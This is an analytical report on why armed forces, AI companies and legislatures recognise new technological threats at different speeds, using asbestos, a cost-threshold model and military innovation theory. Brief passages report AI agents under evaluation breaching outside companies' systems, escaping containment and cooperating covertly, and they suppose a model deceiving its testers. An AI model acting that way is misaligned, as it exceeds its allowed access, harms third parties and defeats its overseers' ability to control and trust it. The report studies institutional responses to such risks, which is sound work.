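# Why some institutions recognise new technological threats sooner than others: armed forces, technology companies and legislatures

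## What it means for an institution to recognise a threat

Threat recognition is an institution's acceptance that a technology could do serious harm. It usually happens in stages. A junior official may see a danger years before a minister mentions it, and more years may pass before anyone spends money on it. Evidence that alarms one institution can also leave another unconcerned. Artificial intelligence has made these differences important, because armed forces, legislatures and the technology companies that build it must now all judge whether it could cause a catastrophe. There are reasons to doubt that armed forces, the natural candidates, recognise such threats first.

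Military officers spend their careers preparing for wars that may never come, so they are used to thinking about unlikely, terrible events. But the harm they train for usually comes from an enemy, and an AI system can also cause harm by failing while their own side is using it. Staff at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose models) can see a new ability or a new kind of failure before outsiders do, but their employer makes its money from the product they would be warning about. Legislators answer to the public, which gives them a reason to care about mass harm, and also a reason to put off dealing with any harm that would come after the next election.

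### Four steps of recognition

The four-step scale of recognition used here was devised for this report and is not established in the literature. Noticing means that someone inside the institution says the danger exists. Stating means that the institution says so through its leaders or official papers. Resourcing means that it gives the problem money, staff or an office. Acting means that it accepts delay, limits or lost revenue to reduce the danger. Institutions usually take these steps in this order, though they sometimes fund an inquiry before they are willing to say anything.

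Management writers Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins have a related idea, the "predictable surprise". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* defines it as a worsening problem that some people know about but that key decision-makers do not put first. Their remedy, as West summarises it in *Best In Brief*, moves from recognition to prioritisation to mobilisation. The four steps divide much the same process at points that tend to leave evidence a historian can date.

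| Step | Armed forces | AI companies | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An officer or defence scientist warns of the danger | A researcher warns colleagues | A member raises it in debate |
| Stating | A defence minister, a service chief or official doctrine names it | The chief executive or company policy names it | A committee report or a resolution names it |
| Resourcing | A budget line or a new unit | A safety team with staff and computing power | Funds for an agency or an inquiry |
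| Acting at a cost | Delaying or limiting a useful weapon | Delaying or limiting a profitable product | Passing a binding law against strong opposition |

Each column contains different people, and comparisons that mix these groups go wrong. A colonel's essay tells us little about what civilian defence leaders believe, and scholars of military innovation disagree about which of the two groups drives change. A researcher's worry does not commit a company's executives to act. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that individual members of the US Congress demanded urgent action in August 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Those members had noticed the threat, but a chamber acts only when a majority votes. For the same reason, surveys of officers or legislators are evidence of little more than noticing.

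British governments took a century to go from noticing the danger of asbestos to banning it. Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, begins with Lucy Deane, a factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to go further. Serious effort began in 1928, when Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, began work that became a study of 363 asbestos workers. The 1930 report found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of the group and in 66 percent of those with twenty or more years in the trade. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969, and the government did not adopt a ban on all asbestos until 1998. The delay between noticing the danger and acting to reduce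 it was therefore 33 years if one counts the weakly enforced rules of 1931, and a hundred years if one counts only the ban.

### Whose technology, and what kind of catastrophe

Much of the history of military threat recognition concerns adversary threats, meaning harm from a rival's use of a technology. An own-technology hazard, such as asbestos, is harm from a technology that the institution itself builds, owns or relies on. Recognising an adversary threat requires a general to think badly of an enemy, which is part of the job, but recognising an own-technology hazard can mean finding fault with a weapon that the service has paid for and trained on, and that has made some officers' careers. An institution that is quick to recognise one kind of threat may still be slow to recognise the other.

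Adopting a technology is also different from recognising it as a threat. An armed force that buys AI early shows that it expects AI to be useful, but it may not have considered what happens when the system goes wrong. The more it relies on the system, the more disruptive an honest warning would be.

From here on, "AI catastrophic risk" means the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable, lasting harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Researchers have categorised the dangers in many ways, and Chin's survey of these schemes finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Three routes to catastrophe are enough for comparing institutions, although they leave out slower social damage such as mass unemployment.

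In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. In an accident, a system fails and causes harm that nobody intended. Chin borrows here from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex, tightly linked system can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as designed. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people have no ready way to regain control.

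*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control and found that they vary. Whether an institution has recognised the threat therefore depends partly on the definition used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower bar, requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their stronger sense. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel concluded that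 a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The same threat can fall into different categories for different institutions. When a hostile state uses AI to attack, a defence ministry faces an adversary threat, while the company whose model the attackers used faces an own-technology hazard. Loss of control is an own-technology hazard for whoever built or deployed the system. Loss of control over a rival country's system fits neither category well, because the danger comes from the system rather than the rival's intentions. An institution practised in reading hostile intentions could badly misread such a case.

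### A threshold for raising the alarm

A model from medicine helps explain why one institution sounds an alarm while another, looking at the same facts, keeps quiet. Doctors often have to treat before they are sure of the disease, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting cases. A clinician may treat for malaria when malaria is not very probable, because delay can kill. The same clinician will want near certainty before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious spot on the lung. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's formal version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* expresses the rule as a comparison of losses, in which the doctor weights each possible loss by its probability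 and chooses the action with the lower total.

Put an institution in the doctor's place. Let p be the probability it gives to the threat being real. Let C_false be the cost that the institution would itself bear from a false alarm, such as wasted money, ridicule or lost sales, and C_miss the cost that it would itself bear from staying silent about a real threat. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper course when

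p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Institutions can have different thresholds for sounding an alarm because they stand to lose different amounts from a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air-defence staff loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 99 from a missed attack. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. If a company's losses are 1 and 4, perhaps because customers and strangers would bear most of the harm, its threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. When both put the probability at 5 percent, the staff sounds the alarm and the company does not, although neither has made a factual or arithmetical error.

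In September 1854, during a cholera outbreak that killed about 500 people in ten days, the London physician John Snow advised the authorities to disable the Broad Street water pump. Most doctors rejected the theory that dirty water spread the disease. But weak evidence was enough to justify acting because, as the European Environment Agency points out, disabling the pump wrongly would have angered and inconvenienced some residents, while leaving it alone wrongly would have led to more deaths.

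In the model, the two costs reflect an institution's incentives. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short term, while the costs of inaction are more diffuse and come later. Turner Brothers, the British asbestos manufacturer, made almost £9 million in its peak year, 1965. According to Gee and Greenberg, sick workers, their families, the health service, insurers and building owners bore most of the damage. The firm arranged to pay claims of up to £1 billion only in 1994. A director in 1965 who considered only the company's interests therefore had a high threshold.

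By 1918, a year after the British inquiry had found too little to act on, American and Canadian insurance companies were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer that misses a hazard pays the claims, whereas a government department does not, and this may have led insurers to act on a lower probability of harm. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the insurers may instead have had better evidence that harm was probable.

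Professional culture, meaning an occupation's shared beliefs about its job, evidence and careers, determines which signals change an institution's assessment of a threat. Deane and the women inspectors who followed her had no medical training, and Gee and Greenberg suggest that their observations might not have passed for expert opinion. Nobody responded to their reports, even to refute them. Similarly, a military headquarters that trusts intelligence reports could ignore a software engineer's worry, and a technology company that trusts benchmark scores could ignore an intelligence report.

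Planning habits, such as wargames, contingency plans, red teams (staff who play the attacker) and threat assessments, determine how often anyone works out p. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true probability of a disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. An institution that reviews the matter every year will sound the alarm after about a year if its threshold is 1 percent, and after about twenty years if its threshold is 20 percent. If the institution with the 20 percent threshold looks only every fifteen years, it will find the probability still below its threshold at year fifteen and sound the alarm at year thirty. Hazards from an institution's own technology are especially easy to leave unwatched. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's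 escapes, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace.

The same arithmetic applies to each of the four steps. A false alarm does little harm if the response is a memo and a great deal if it is a cancelled product, so each step has its own threshold. An institution can spend years with a p high enough to justify speeches but too low to justify sacrifices. People within an institution also have different thresholds. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked an outside epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study its workers. Doll found ten times the expected risk of lung cancer among those with long exposure, and the directors tried to suppress the result.

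Hardly any institution does this calculation explicitly, and for AI nobody could do it with much precision. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that each class of catastrophe may have its own distribution of losses, of unknown shape. The model also fits companies less well when disasters are very large, because a bankrupt firm has nothing more to lose. A disaster that kills ten million people may cost the firm's owners no more than one that only ruins the business. Beyond that point, the firm's threshold stops falling as the possible harm grows, while the threshold that would suit the public continues to fall. Legislators are supposed to close this gap, but they also have reason to fear false alarms. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

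### Hindsight and the warnings that came to nothing

Asbestos looks like a hundred-year scandal partly because we know how it ended. In *Too little, too late?*, Bartrip (1998) reviewed the factory inspectors' reports and found that the early warnings were very small. The 1899 volume gives asbestos less than six lines in 536 pages, and an 891-page textbook on dangerous trades from 1902 mentions it once. The industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921, the disease developed slowly and looked like tuberculosis, and workers who fell ill left the factory, so inspectors no longer saw them. Bartrip argues that the inspectorate moved fast once it took the matter up in 1928, and that nobody involved at the time accused it of delay.

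That defence is more convincing for the speed of the response after 1928 than for the thirty years before. Thomas Legge, a medical inspector for most of that period, later wrote that opportunities for discovery and prevention had been "badly missed", and Gee and Greenberg note that nobody followed up the first reports with surveys of workers, though these were possible even then. Bartrip's caution about method still holds, because anyone who dates recognition from the first passing mention in an archive will find a long delay almost everywhere. It is fairer to compare a warning with the other matters the same officials faced, and to judge each warning by how strong it looked before anyone knew which would prove right.

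People also remember the warnings that came true. All fourteen case studies in the European Environment Agency's volume concern hazards that governments had once thought harmless. The editors also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit examples, but judged none suitable, including the "millennium bug". Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and accepted only four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled.

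The low count of four out of 88 depends on strict rules. Hansen and Tickner required both that a regulator had acted and that scientists had since reached high confidence that the feared risk was absent. These rules excluded alarms that led to no regulation, which are the ones that matter for noticing and stating a threat. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study could label even nonexistent risks as real. The 88 were also a list of complaints rather than a sample of everything regulators did, so the figure is not an error rate.

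Leaving out false alarms distorts a comparison of institutions. A staff that warned of every new technology would rank first in any comparison based only on disasters, and would look far-sighted. Its false alarms would not prove it foolish either. If an institution is right to warn of threats with a 1 percent chance of occurring, and estimates that chance correctly, about 99 in 100 such warnings will come to nothing. Some will do harm, as the swine flu campaign did by causing deaths and drawing resources away from other health risks. To tell good judgement from habitual pessimism, one needs a record of what the same people feared at the time that never happened. Archives keep that record much less carefully than they keep warnings that came true.

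## What military innovation theory predicts

The threshold model treats an institution as a single decision-maker with one estimate of the danger. Scholars of military innovation look inside the institution, at who wants change, who resists it and who wins. By military innovation they mean a major change in how an armed force fights or organises itself, not merely the purchase of new equipment. The political scientist Stephen Rosen's demanding definition, quoted in *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), requires a main combat arm to change its ideas of how to operate and to drop or demote some of its old missions. By this standard, a navy has innovated if it builds its fleet around carriers, but not if it just buys aircraft to spot targets for its battleships.

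These scholars wanted to explain military change, and most of them said little about how anyone first recognises a danger. But armed forces often change because someone fears losing a war, so each theory implies something about who will notice a new threat and who will be slow to act on it.

### Ministers, generals and rivals

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. According to Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), scholars often call Posen the father of the field. Posen started from the theory that large organisations run on routines. A new way of fighting makes existing plans less certain and existing skills less valuable, so armed forces left to themselves will change little. Political leaders worry instead about the balance of power. When a rival grows stronger, they look harder at their own forces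 and intervene if they dislike what they find. Civilians rarely know enough to redesign an army, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who will work with outsiders against their own hierarchy.

In Posen's account, British ministers pushed an air force devoted to bombing to accept fighter defences it did not want, and Hitler backed the German officers who advocated tank warfare. French politicians mostly left their army alone, and it kept to "methodical battle", a slow style of fighting under tight central control.

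If Posen is right, ministers should state a new threat before service chiefs do, once a rival makes visible gains. A maverick may notice it earlier still but has no authority to speak for the institution. The prediction's weak point is its reliance on visible gains. Herzog and Kunertova (2024) point out in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* that the military usefulness of AI is often less tangible than that of earlier innovations such as improved radar or nuclear weapons. The capabilities of a rival's software are much harder for a minister to measure than the size of its bomber fleet.

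Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), argues that Posen gave civilians credit for changes that officers had already begun. Ministers can speed up such changes, but they do not decide which officers are promoted to senior rank. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare to fight guerrillas, but the army complied on paper while officers who did that work gained little for their careers. Rosen also disputes Posen's account of British air defence, a disagreement discussed further in this report's history of radar.

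Rosen argues that peacetime change begins when respected senior officers conclude that the security environment has shifted. They develop a new "theory of victory", an account of how the next war will be won, and turn it into new tasks for the force. They then create a promotion path so that officers who practise these tasks can reach high rank. Admiral William Moffett did this for naval aviation in the United States between the wars. Rosen describes a similar process for amphibious assault in the Marine Corps and helicopter-borne troops in the army. The Royal Navy's carrier aviation is one of the failures. It had supporters, but the officers who flew had no secure path to the top ranks.

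Rosen's successful innovators began without good intelligence about a particular enemy weapon. The Americans knew little about the Japanese navy, but the US Navy learned what carriers might do by playing war games in the 1920s, before it had much hardware or any battle experience. This part of the theory is the most relevant to recognising threats. A force that regularly games future wars should see some threats early, even without intelligence about them.

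Armed forces will still act slowly, because a lieutenant needs decades to become an admiral, and Rosen advises planners to think 20 to 30 years ahead. Promotion also affects who dares to warn. In the terms of the threshold model, a false alarm does less personal harm to an officer with a secure career path. Without one, an officer who campaigns in public may only harden the service's resistance, as Rosen thinks the American air-power advocate Billy Mitchell did.

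Posen and Rosen both look for the cause of change at home, whereas Zisk, in *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), finds a "doctrine race" between countries alongside the Cold War arms race. Soviet officers watched how their Western counterparts planned to fight and reacted when those plans changed. Zisk examines Soviet reactions to Flexible Response (NATO's plan to answer an attack in stages rather than with immediate all-out nuclear war), the Schlesinger Doctrine (an American plan for limited nuclear strikes) and Western plans for striking deep behind the front. Civilian experts also reacted, and Zisk found that their involvement did not necessarily cause conflict with the generals. Under Gorbachev, officers helped to shape the policy of "defensive defence".

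Officers in Zisk's account are much more alert than those in Posen's, but only to a fairly narrow set of signs, such as a rival's new field manual or a large exercise. They may learn nothing from a capability that the rival has not yet written into its doctrine. The theory therefore predicts that they will recognise a rival's AI quickly once the rival starts training with it, and perhaps not before.

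### What officers are disposed to see

In *Imagining War* (first published in 1997), Kier argues that an army's culture determines how its officers interpret the limits civilians set, such as how long conscripts serve. She disputes the common view that armed forces naturally prefer to attack. After France cut conscription to one year in 1928, French officers built a defensive doctrine because they believed that men with so little training could only defend. Kier argues that the law did not require this conclusion, and that officers with other beliefs could have drawn a different one.

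If a parliament required a human to approve every strike an AI system proposes, officers in one force might conclude that they should keep the system in an advisory role, while officers in another might conclude that they need to approve strikes faster. According to Kier's theory, an outsider could not tell from the law alone which conclusion officers would reach.

In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the historian Douglas Porch attributes the defeat to how badly France and Britain carried out their doctrines, not to the doctrines themselves. If so, Kier may still be right about where the French doctrine came from, but the defeat is poor evidence that culture blinded anyone.

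Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) comes closest to a direct study of threat recognition. It examines the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that precision weapons and information technology had changed the nature of war. Farley's account in *Sunday Book Review* begins with the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Egyptian soldiers used guided weapons to destroy better-trained Israeli forces from a distance. Soviet theorists concluded that such weapons would erase old distinctions between attack and defence, and would let an army wreck an opponent's headquarters and reserves before a battle had properly begun. American officers had better technology but saw it mainly as a way to do familiar things more effectively, and they did not think seriously along Soviet lines until the early 1990s. According to Griffin, Israel was the first to use the new capabilities in combat,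 but in a narrowly tactical way.

The Soviet Union was the country worst placed to build the weapons, but it was the first to understand them. Adamsky attributes this to habits of thought, saying that Soviet officers were trained to see the history of war as a series of revolutions, while Americans were inclined to solve the practical problem in front of them. The three cases cannot exclude the simpler explanation that the Soviet Union, being behind, had more to fear from the new weapons and more reason to think hard about them. Farley notes that the cases are not independent, since each country was watching the others, and doubts that Adamsky's framework could have predicted what it explains. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their forecasting scheme for much the same reason.

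The Soviet Union gained little from early recognition because, by the time the army had broadly agreed on the theory, the state could no longer afford the equipment.

### What change costs, and who starts it

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that how widely an innovation spreads depends on what Horowitz calls adoption capacity. Every innovation requires a certain amount of money ("financial intensity") and reorganisation, and an institution can manage the reorganisation only if it has enough "organisational capital", roughly the ability to change itself. Horowitz judges financial intensity by the unit cost of the new equipment and by whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational capital is harder to observe, so he infers it from how much an organisation spends on experiments, how long it has existed and how broadly it defines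 its main task. Age matters because older organisations tend to have more routines and more people who can block changes.

Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes four innovations. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies stopped competing, relied on the United States for protection, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts how a terrorist group recruits, trains and keeps its experts. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, did not. Britain's launch of the *Dreadnought* in 1906 made existing battleships obsolete, which helped Germany because it had a smaller old fleet to replace.

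Much military AI comes from commercial software, so the theory suggests that the need to reorganise will hold forces back more than price will. The forces with the best record under the old methods should be among the slowest to change. The theory predicts how forces will act on an innovation, but Horowitz says almost nothing about how they notice one, because the theory applies "once states have the necessary exposure to an innovation" and assumes they have already seen it.

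In 2006 Adam Grissom sorted this literature into four schools, which study civil-military relations (Posen), competition within a service (Rosen), culture, and rivalry between services. Griffin links the last school to Andrew Bacevich's work on the US Army of the 1950s. Only this school implies that rivals may help reveal the hazards of a service's own technology. An air force has little reason to look for faults in its own drones, but it may want to find them in the army's.

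Grissom's main complaint was that all four schools look at the top of the hierarchy, while change often starts in the field. In the Spanish Civil War, German crews fired 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns at Soviet-built tanks and found them very effective. The German army's 1937 review of anti-tank weapons dismissed the gun for that role. The crews' knowledge had not reached the people making the decisions.

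Research since then has filled some of this gap, and a recent survey in Small Wars Journal lists seven schools, including one for change from below. Some of the findings give reason to doubt that crews will raise the alarm. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that when units adapt well on their own, the institution is under less pressure to learn. Nina Kollars similarly found that American soldiers who armoured their own trucks dealt with the immediate problem without necessarily changing the army. An operator who finds an AI tool unreliable may likewise work around it, so that nobody higher up has to solve the problem.

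### How far the theories stretch

Most of these theories are about why armed forces adopt new weapons and methods, so they may be poor guides to how those forces recognise threats.

The field's choice of cases makes this worse. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, observes that scholars have built and tested almost all of these theories on changes that improved performance. Grissom had found in 2006 that scholars hardly ever counted a harmful change as an innovation. Rosen looked for clearly mistaken innovations in the American armed forces and reported finding none. Kuo knew of only two published works in political science that theorised about how innovation can do harm, by Chris Demchak and Jon Lindsay. Both concern complex technology that needs more information than an organisation can manage. The literature therefore has very little on technologies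 that harm their owners.

Kuo compares the British and German armies, which both developed new forms of tank warfare before 1939. German tanks fought alongside infantry and artillery. Britain built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no support, and they performed poorly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. Kuo attributes this to growing commitments and shrinking resources. A service in that position is tempted to bet on a new capability, and cut older ones to pay for it, before it has good evidence that the new one works. If this is right, an overstretched force will be especially reluctant to find fault with a technology on which its plans depend.

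The theories extend reasonably well to threats from adversaries, because preparing for a rival's new weapon usually requires the new units, doctrine and spending that the theories are about. They cover how armed forces fund a response and accept the sacrifices it requires better than how those forces notice the threat. Only Rosen's account of war games, Zisk's of people who watch foreign doctrine and Adamsky's of military theorists offer much on how someone first sees the danger.

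These theories apply much less well to loss of control. Isaacson and colleagues summarise one family of theory, structural realism, which explains what states do by their competition with one another. On this view, incentives to innovate "are nil in the absence of competition". Taken literally, this means a force with no enemy has no reason to deal with a dangerous system of its own. That can't be quite right, since air forces investigate their own crashes in peacetime, but the theory does little to explain how forces respond to dangers that don't come from an enemy.

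To act on a hazard from its own technology, a force may have to delay or limit a useful weapon, whereas most of the successes in this literature involve a force gaining one. Rosen's mechanism depends on officers' careers, and it is hard to build a career on a weapon that the service has decided not to field. The mechanism could still work if testing and safety became respected specialities with their own routes to high rank. That would be a large change, and Rosen's account gives no reason to expect it soon.

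Griffin adds to these doubts by arguing that scholars in the different schools are too polite to each other. They present their explanations as complementary when some of them conflict, so the field seldom discovers which are wrong. The clearest examples are in work on culture. Kier claims that culture has its own causal force but then qualifies the claim, and Adamsky stresses that his cultural account is compatible with explanations based on outside threats. A theory compatible with all its rivals rules out very little, which is a serious fault when the aim is prediction.

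Griffin notes that nearly all the research has been done by serving or former officers, defence think tanks and academics close to the armed forces, who favour work of practical use. They also borrow ideas from management and psychology without much contact with the people who developed them, and sometimes get them wrong. They prefer to study dramatic events and failures to change. They seldom study cases in which refusing to change was right, including the false alarms discussed earlier, when a general ignored a fashionable but mistaken warning.

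Isaacson and colleagues tried to turn the theories into a forecasting tool for the US Army. They tested hypotheses on the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese Army from 1965 to 1970 and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. Their indicators include a serious external threat, a cohesive society, senior officers who champion new ideas and careers open to reformers. All three cases were successes, as the researchers acknowledge in their briefing, so the cases cannot show how often forces with the same features failed to change.

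The literature also does not establish that armed forces resist change more than other organisations do. One argument for studying them separately is that they should be more resistant, because they face no internal competitor and failure would be catastrophic. Griffin replies that scholars of business and public policy find resistance to change nearly everywhere. Judging whether companies and legislatures are any quicker requires theories of firms and parliaments.

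### The theories applied to AI

Recent work that applies these ideas to AI is mostly about how armed forces can adopt it faster. One example is Plumb and Horowitz's (2025) *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that scarcity pushes adversaries towards more lethal choices. This recalls the Soviet theorists Adamsky describes, who also had fewer resources.

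The fullest of these studies is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) by Jake Steckler, a former army aviation officer. It draws on Horowitz and on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that spreading a technology through a country matters more than inventing it. Steckler identifies eight barriers, from culture to industrial capacity, and concludes that they will be hard to lower quickly without an existential threat. A total war with a rival such as China would lower most of them, as Posen would expect. But the threat here is the rival, not the technology, and Steckler worries most that the military will adopt AI too slowly.

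One of Steckler's examples is still relevant to hazards from an institution's own technology. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache attack helicopters with ageing Shadow drones. The pairing did not work well, and some units left the drones behind when they went to war, but the army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that promoted people for persisting and for reporting success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to pass on bad news. In 2021 the army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Shadow was disappointing rather than dangerous, but a warning that an AI system was behaving strangely would have to go up the same chain of command, through people with the same reasons to report success.

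Another obstacle, according to Rosen's work on wartime change, is that armed forces at war learn slowly until they find the right measure of success. Steckler reports an official's account that AI raised the number of targets the American military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 once its Maven system incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. A headquarters that judges the system by targets per day will consider it a great success, but it will learn about wrong targets or odd behaviour by the model only if somebody counts those too.

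Civilian leaders are intervening, as Posen would predict, but their aim is to speed up adoption. President Trump's AI Action Plan calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) welcomes the Pentagon's removal of barriers to adoption over the previous 18 months, but raises the question of whether the department can evaluate AI systems before deploying them. Steckler also warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers. Fear of a rival can thus help a force recognise the threat from that rival's AI sooner, but also leave it more vulnerable to failures in its own AI systems.

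It can also change how people describe an accident. Herzog and Kunertova report that analysts fear accidents will become much more likely if autocracies move first in AI, and that experts in Brussels believe NATO investment will promote responsible use. Both may be true, but this view of accidents is convenient because it turns a hazard of the technology into a reason to build it first.

The predictions below are extrapolations, since none of the original works is about AI. On the threat from a rival's AI, the theories differ mainly on who will notice first. On loss of control, most of them predict that recognition will be slow. The most likely exceptions are a rival service looking for faults and an operator who sees the system fail.

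| Theory | A rival's advanced AI | Loss of control over one's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posen: civilian intervention | Ministers take alarm as the rival gains, and push reluctant service chiefs with help from mavericks | Late: no rival's gain alarms ministers, who may be pressing for faster adoption |
| Rosen: senior officers and promotion | Early noticing where officers game future wars; full change takes a generation of promotions | Noticing only if the games include failures of one's own systems; acting only if safety work leads to high rank |
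| Rivalry between services | Each service stresses the threats that its own weapons could meet | A service sees faults in another service's systems sooner than in its own |
| Zisk: reaction to foreign doctrine | Quick once the rival's doctrine or exercises change; slow while the capability stays hidden | Little reaction, unless a rival changes its own doctrine on controlling AI |
| Kier: organisational culture | Depends on what officers believe their force can do within civilian limits | Earlier where officers prize tight control, later where they prize speed |
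| Adamsky: national culture | Theorists in a force that is behind may grasp the significance before the builders do | Builders treat AI as a better tool and miss a change in kind |
| Horowitz: adoption capacity | Rich and flexible forces adopt; others find allies or countermeasures | No prediction about noticing; old and successful forces are slow to add safeguards that require reorganisation |
| Grissom: change from below | Front-line units notice first, once they meet the system in use | Operators notice first, but their workarounds may keep the news from headquarters |

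## What theories of companies and legislatures predict

Most research on how companies respond to threats is about commercial threats, such as a rival's product or a technology that takes away customers. Research on legislatures is mostly about how they supervise government agencies and choose which problems to work on. Little of this research was done with catastrophes in mind, so the theories need some adapting before they can be used to make predictions about AI.

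### What a company notices and what it pays for

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the organisation theorist William Ocasio starts from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. He argues that what managers do depends on which issues they attend to, and that this depends more on their situation than on their personalities. The firm creates those situations by deciding who goes to which meeting, what is on the agenda, which reports managers receive and what counts as success. Ocasio calls meetings, reports and budget requests "channels", and illustrates their effect on attention with a committee that is more likely to think about manufacturing problems if it meets in a factory.

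An AI company that reviews rivals' products at a weekly launch meeting will notice a competitor's release within days. A researcher's finding that a model deceives its testers may go to a different meeting, where nobody can decide whether to delay the launch. Ocasio and Joseph (2005), in *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation*, describe strategy as the product of networks of operational and governance channels, some tightly linked and others loosely. Where the link is loose, staff can notice a danger that executives never discuss. A company that pays people to look for dangerous behaviour in its models should therefore notice it early, but may not act on it.

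A company that moved its safety reports into the launch meeting and behaved exactly as before would be evidence against Ocasio's model. So would one that kept the same meetings but changed course because it had a new chief executive, though a defender could explain this case away because Ocasio counts the "players" among the structures that direct attention. Ocasio also presents the model as a set of concepts and mechanisms rather than a full theory of how firms behave. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, 2024) correctly calls it an influential perspective, but its influence doesn't show that its predictions have been correct.

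Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) explains why a company may recognise a new technology but not pursue it. In 1985 engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of disk drives for desktop computers, built working prototypes of a smaller drive. Seagate's main customers wanted more storage, not smaller drives, and managers shelved the project, following the sensible rule of spending money on what their best customers wanted. A start-up, Conner Peripherals, sold small drives to makers of portable computers instead.

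Christensen was writing about missed markets, but his rule also has a consequence for hazards. Large customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their accounts, but hardly any will pay extra for a lower chance of mass death, since most of the benefit goes to strangers. The rule therefore predicts that companies will fund work on failures that annoy customers before work on failures that endanger everyone. Evidence that companies regularly paid for expensive protections their customers did not want would count against this prediction. When Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of Christensen's own examples, only seven fitted every element of his original theory.

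In the threshold model, companies also act late because strangers would bear most of the harm. Liability can lower a company's threshold. If the invented company with the 20 percent threshold had to pay 99 units after a disaster instead of 4, its threshold would fall to 1 percent. Competition raises the threshold, because a company that delays a product alone may lose customers to its rivals. If companies facing heavy liability acted no sooner than companies facing none, that would be evidence against this explanation.

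### How companies behave once alarmed

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make organisations rigid. They used "threat" to mean, as Amabile and Conti (1999) put it, an external event in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests. People under threat take in less information, and fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both changes push the organisation towards what it already does best. This may save it if the old response still works, but it makes matters worse if the world has changed radically.

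The theory also bears on hazards from an institution's own technology. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, explains that a group becomes more united when it blames an outsider and expects to win. When it blames its own deficiencies, or expects to lose, cohesion falls, dissent appears and leaders lose some control. An AI company's staff should therefore unite behind their managers over a rival's new model, but argue over a dangerous fault in their own. This would give executives who want less dissent a motive to talk about the rival.

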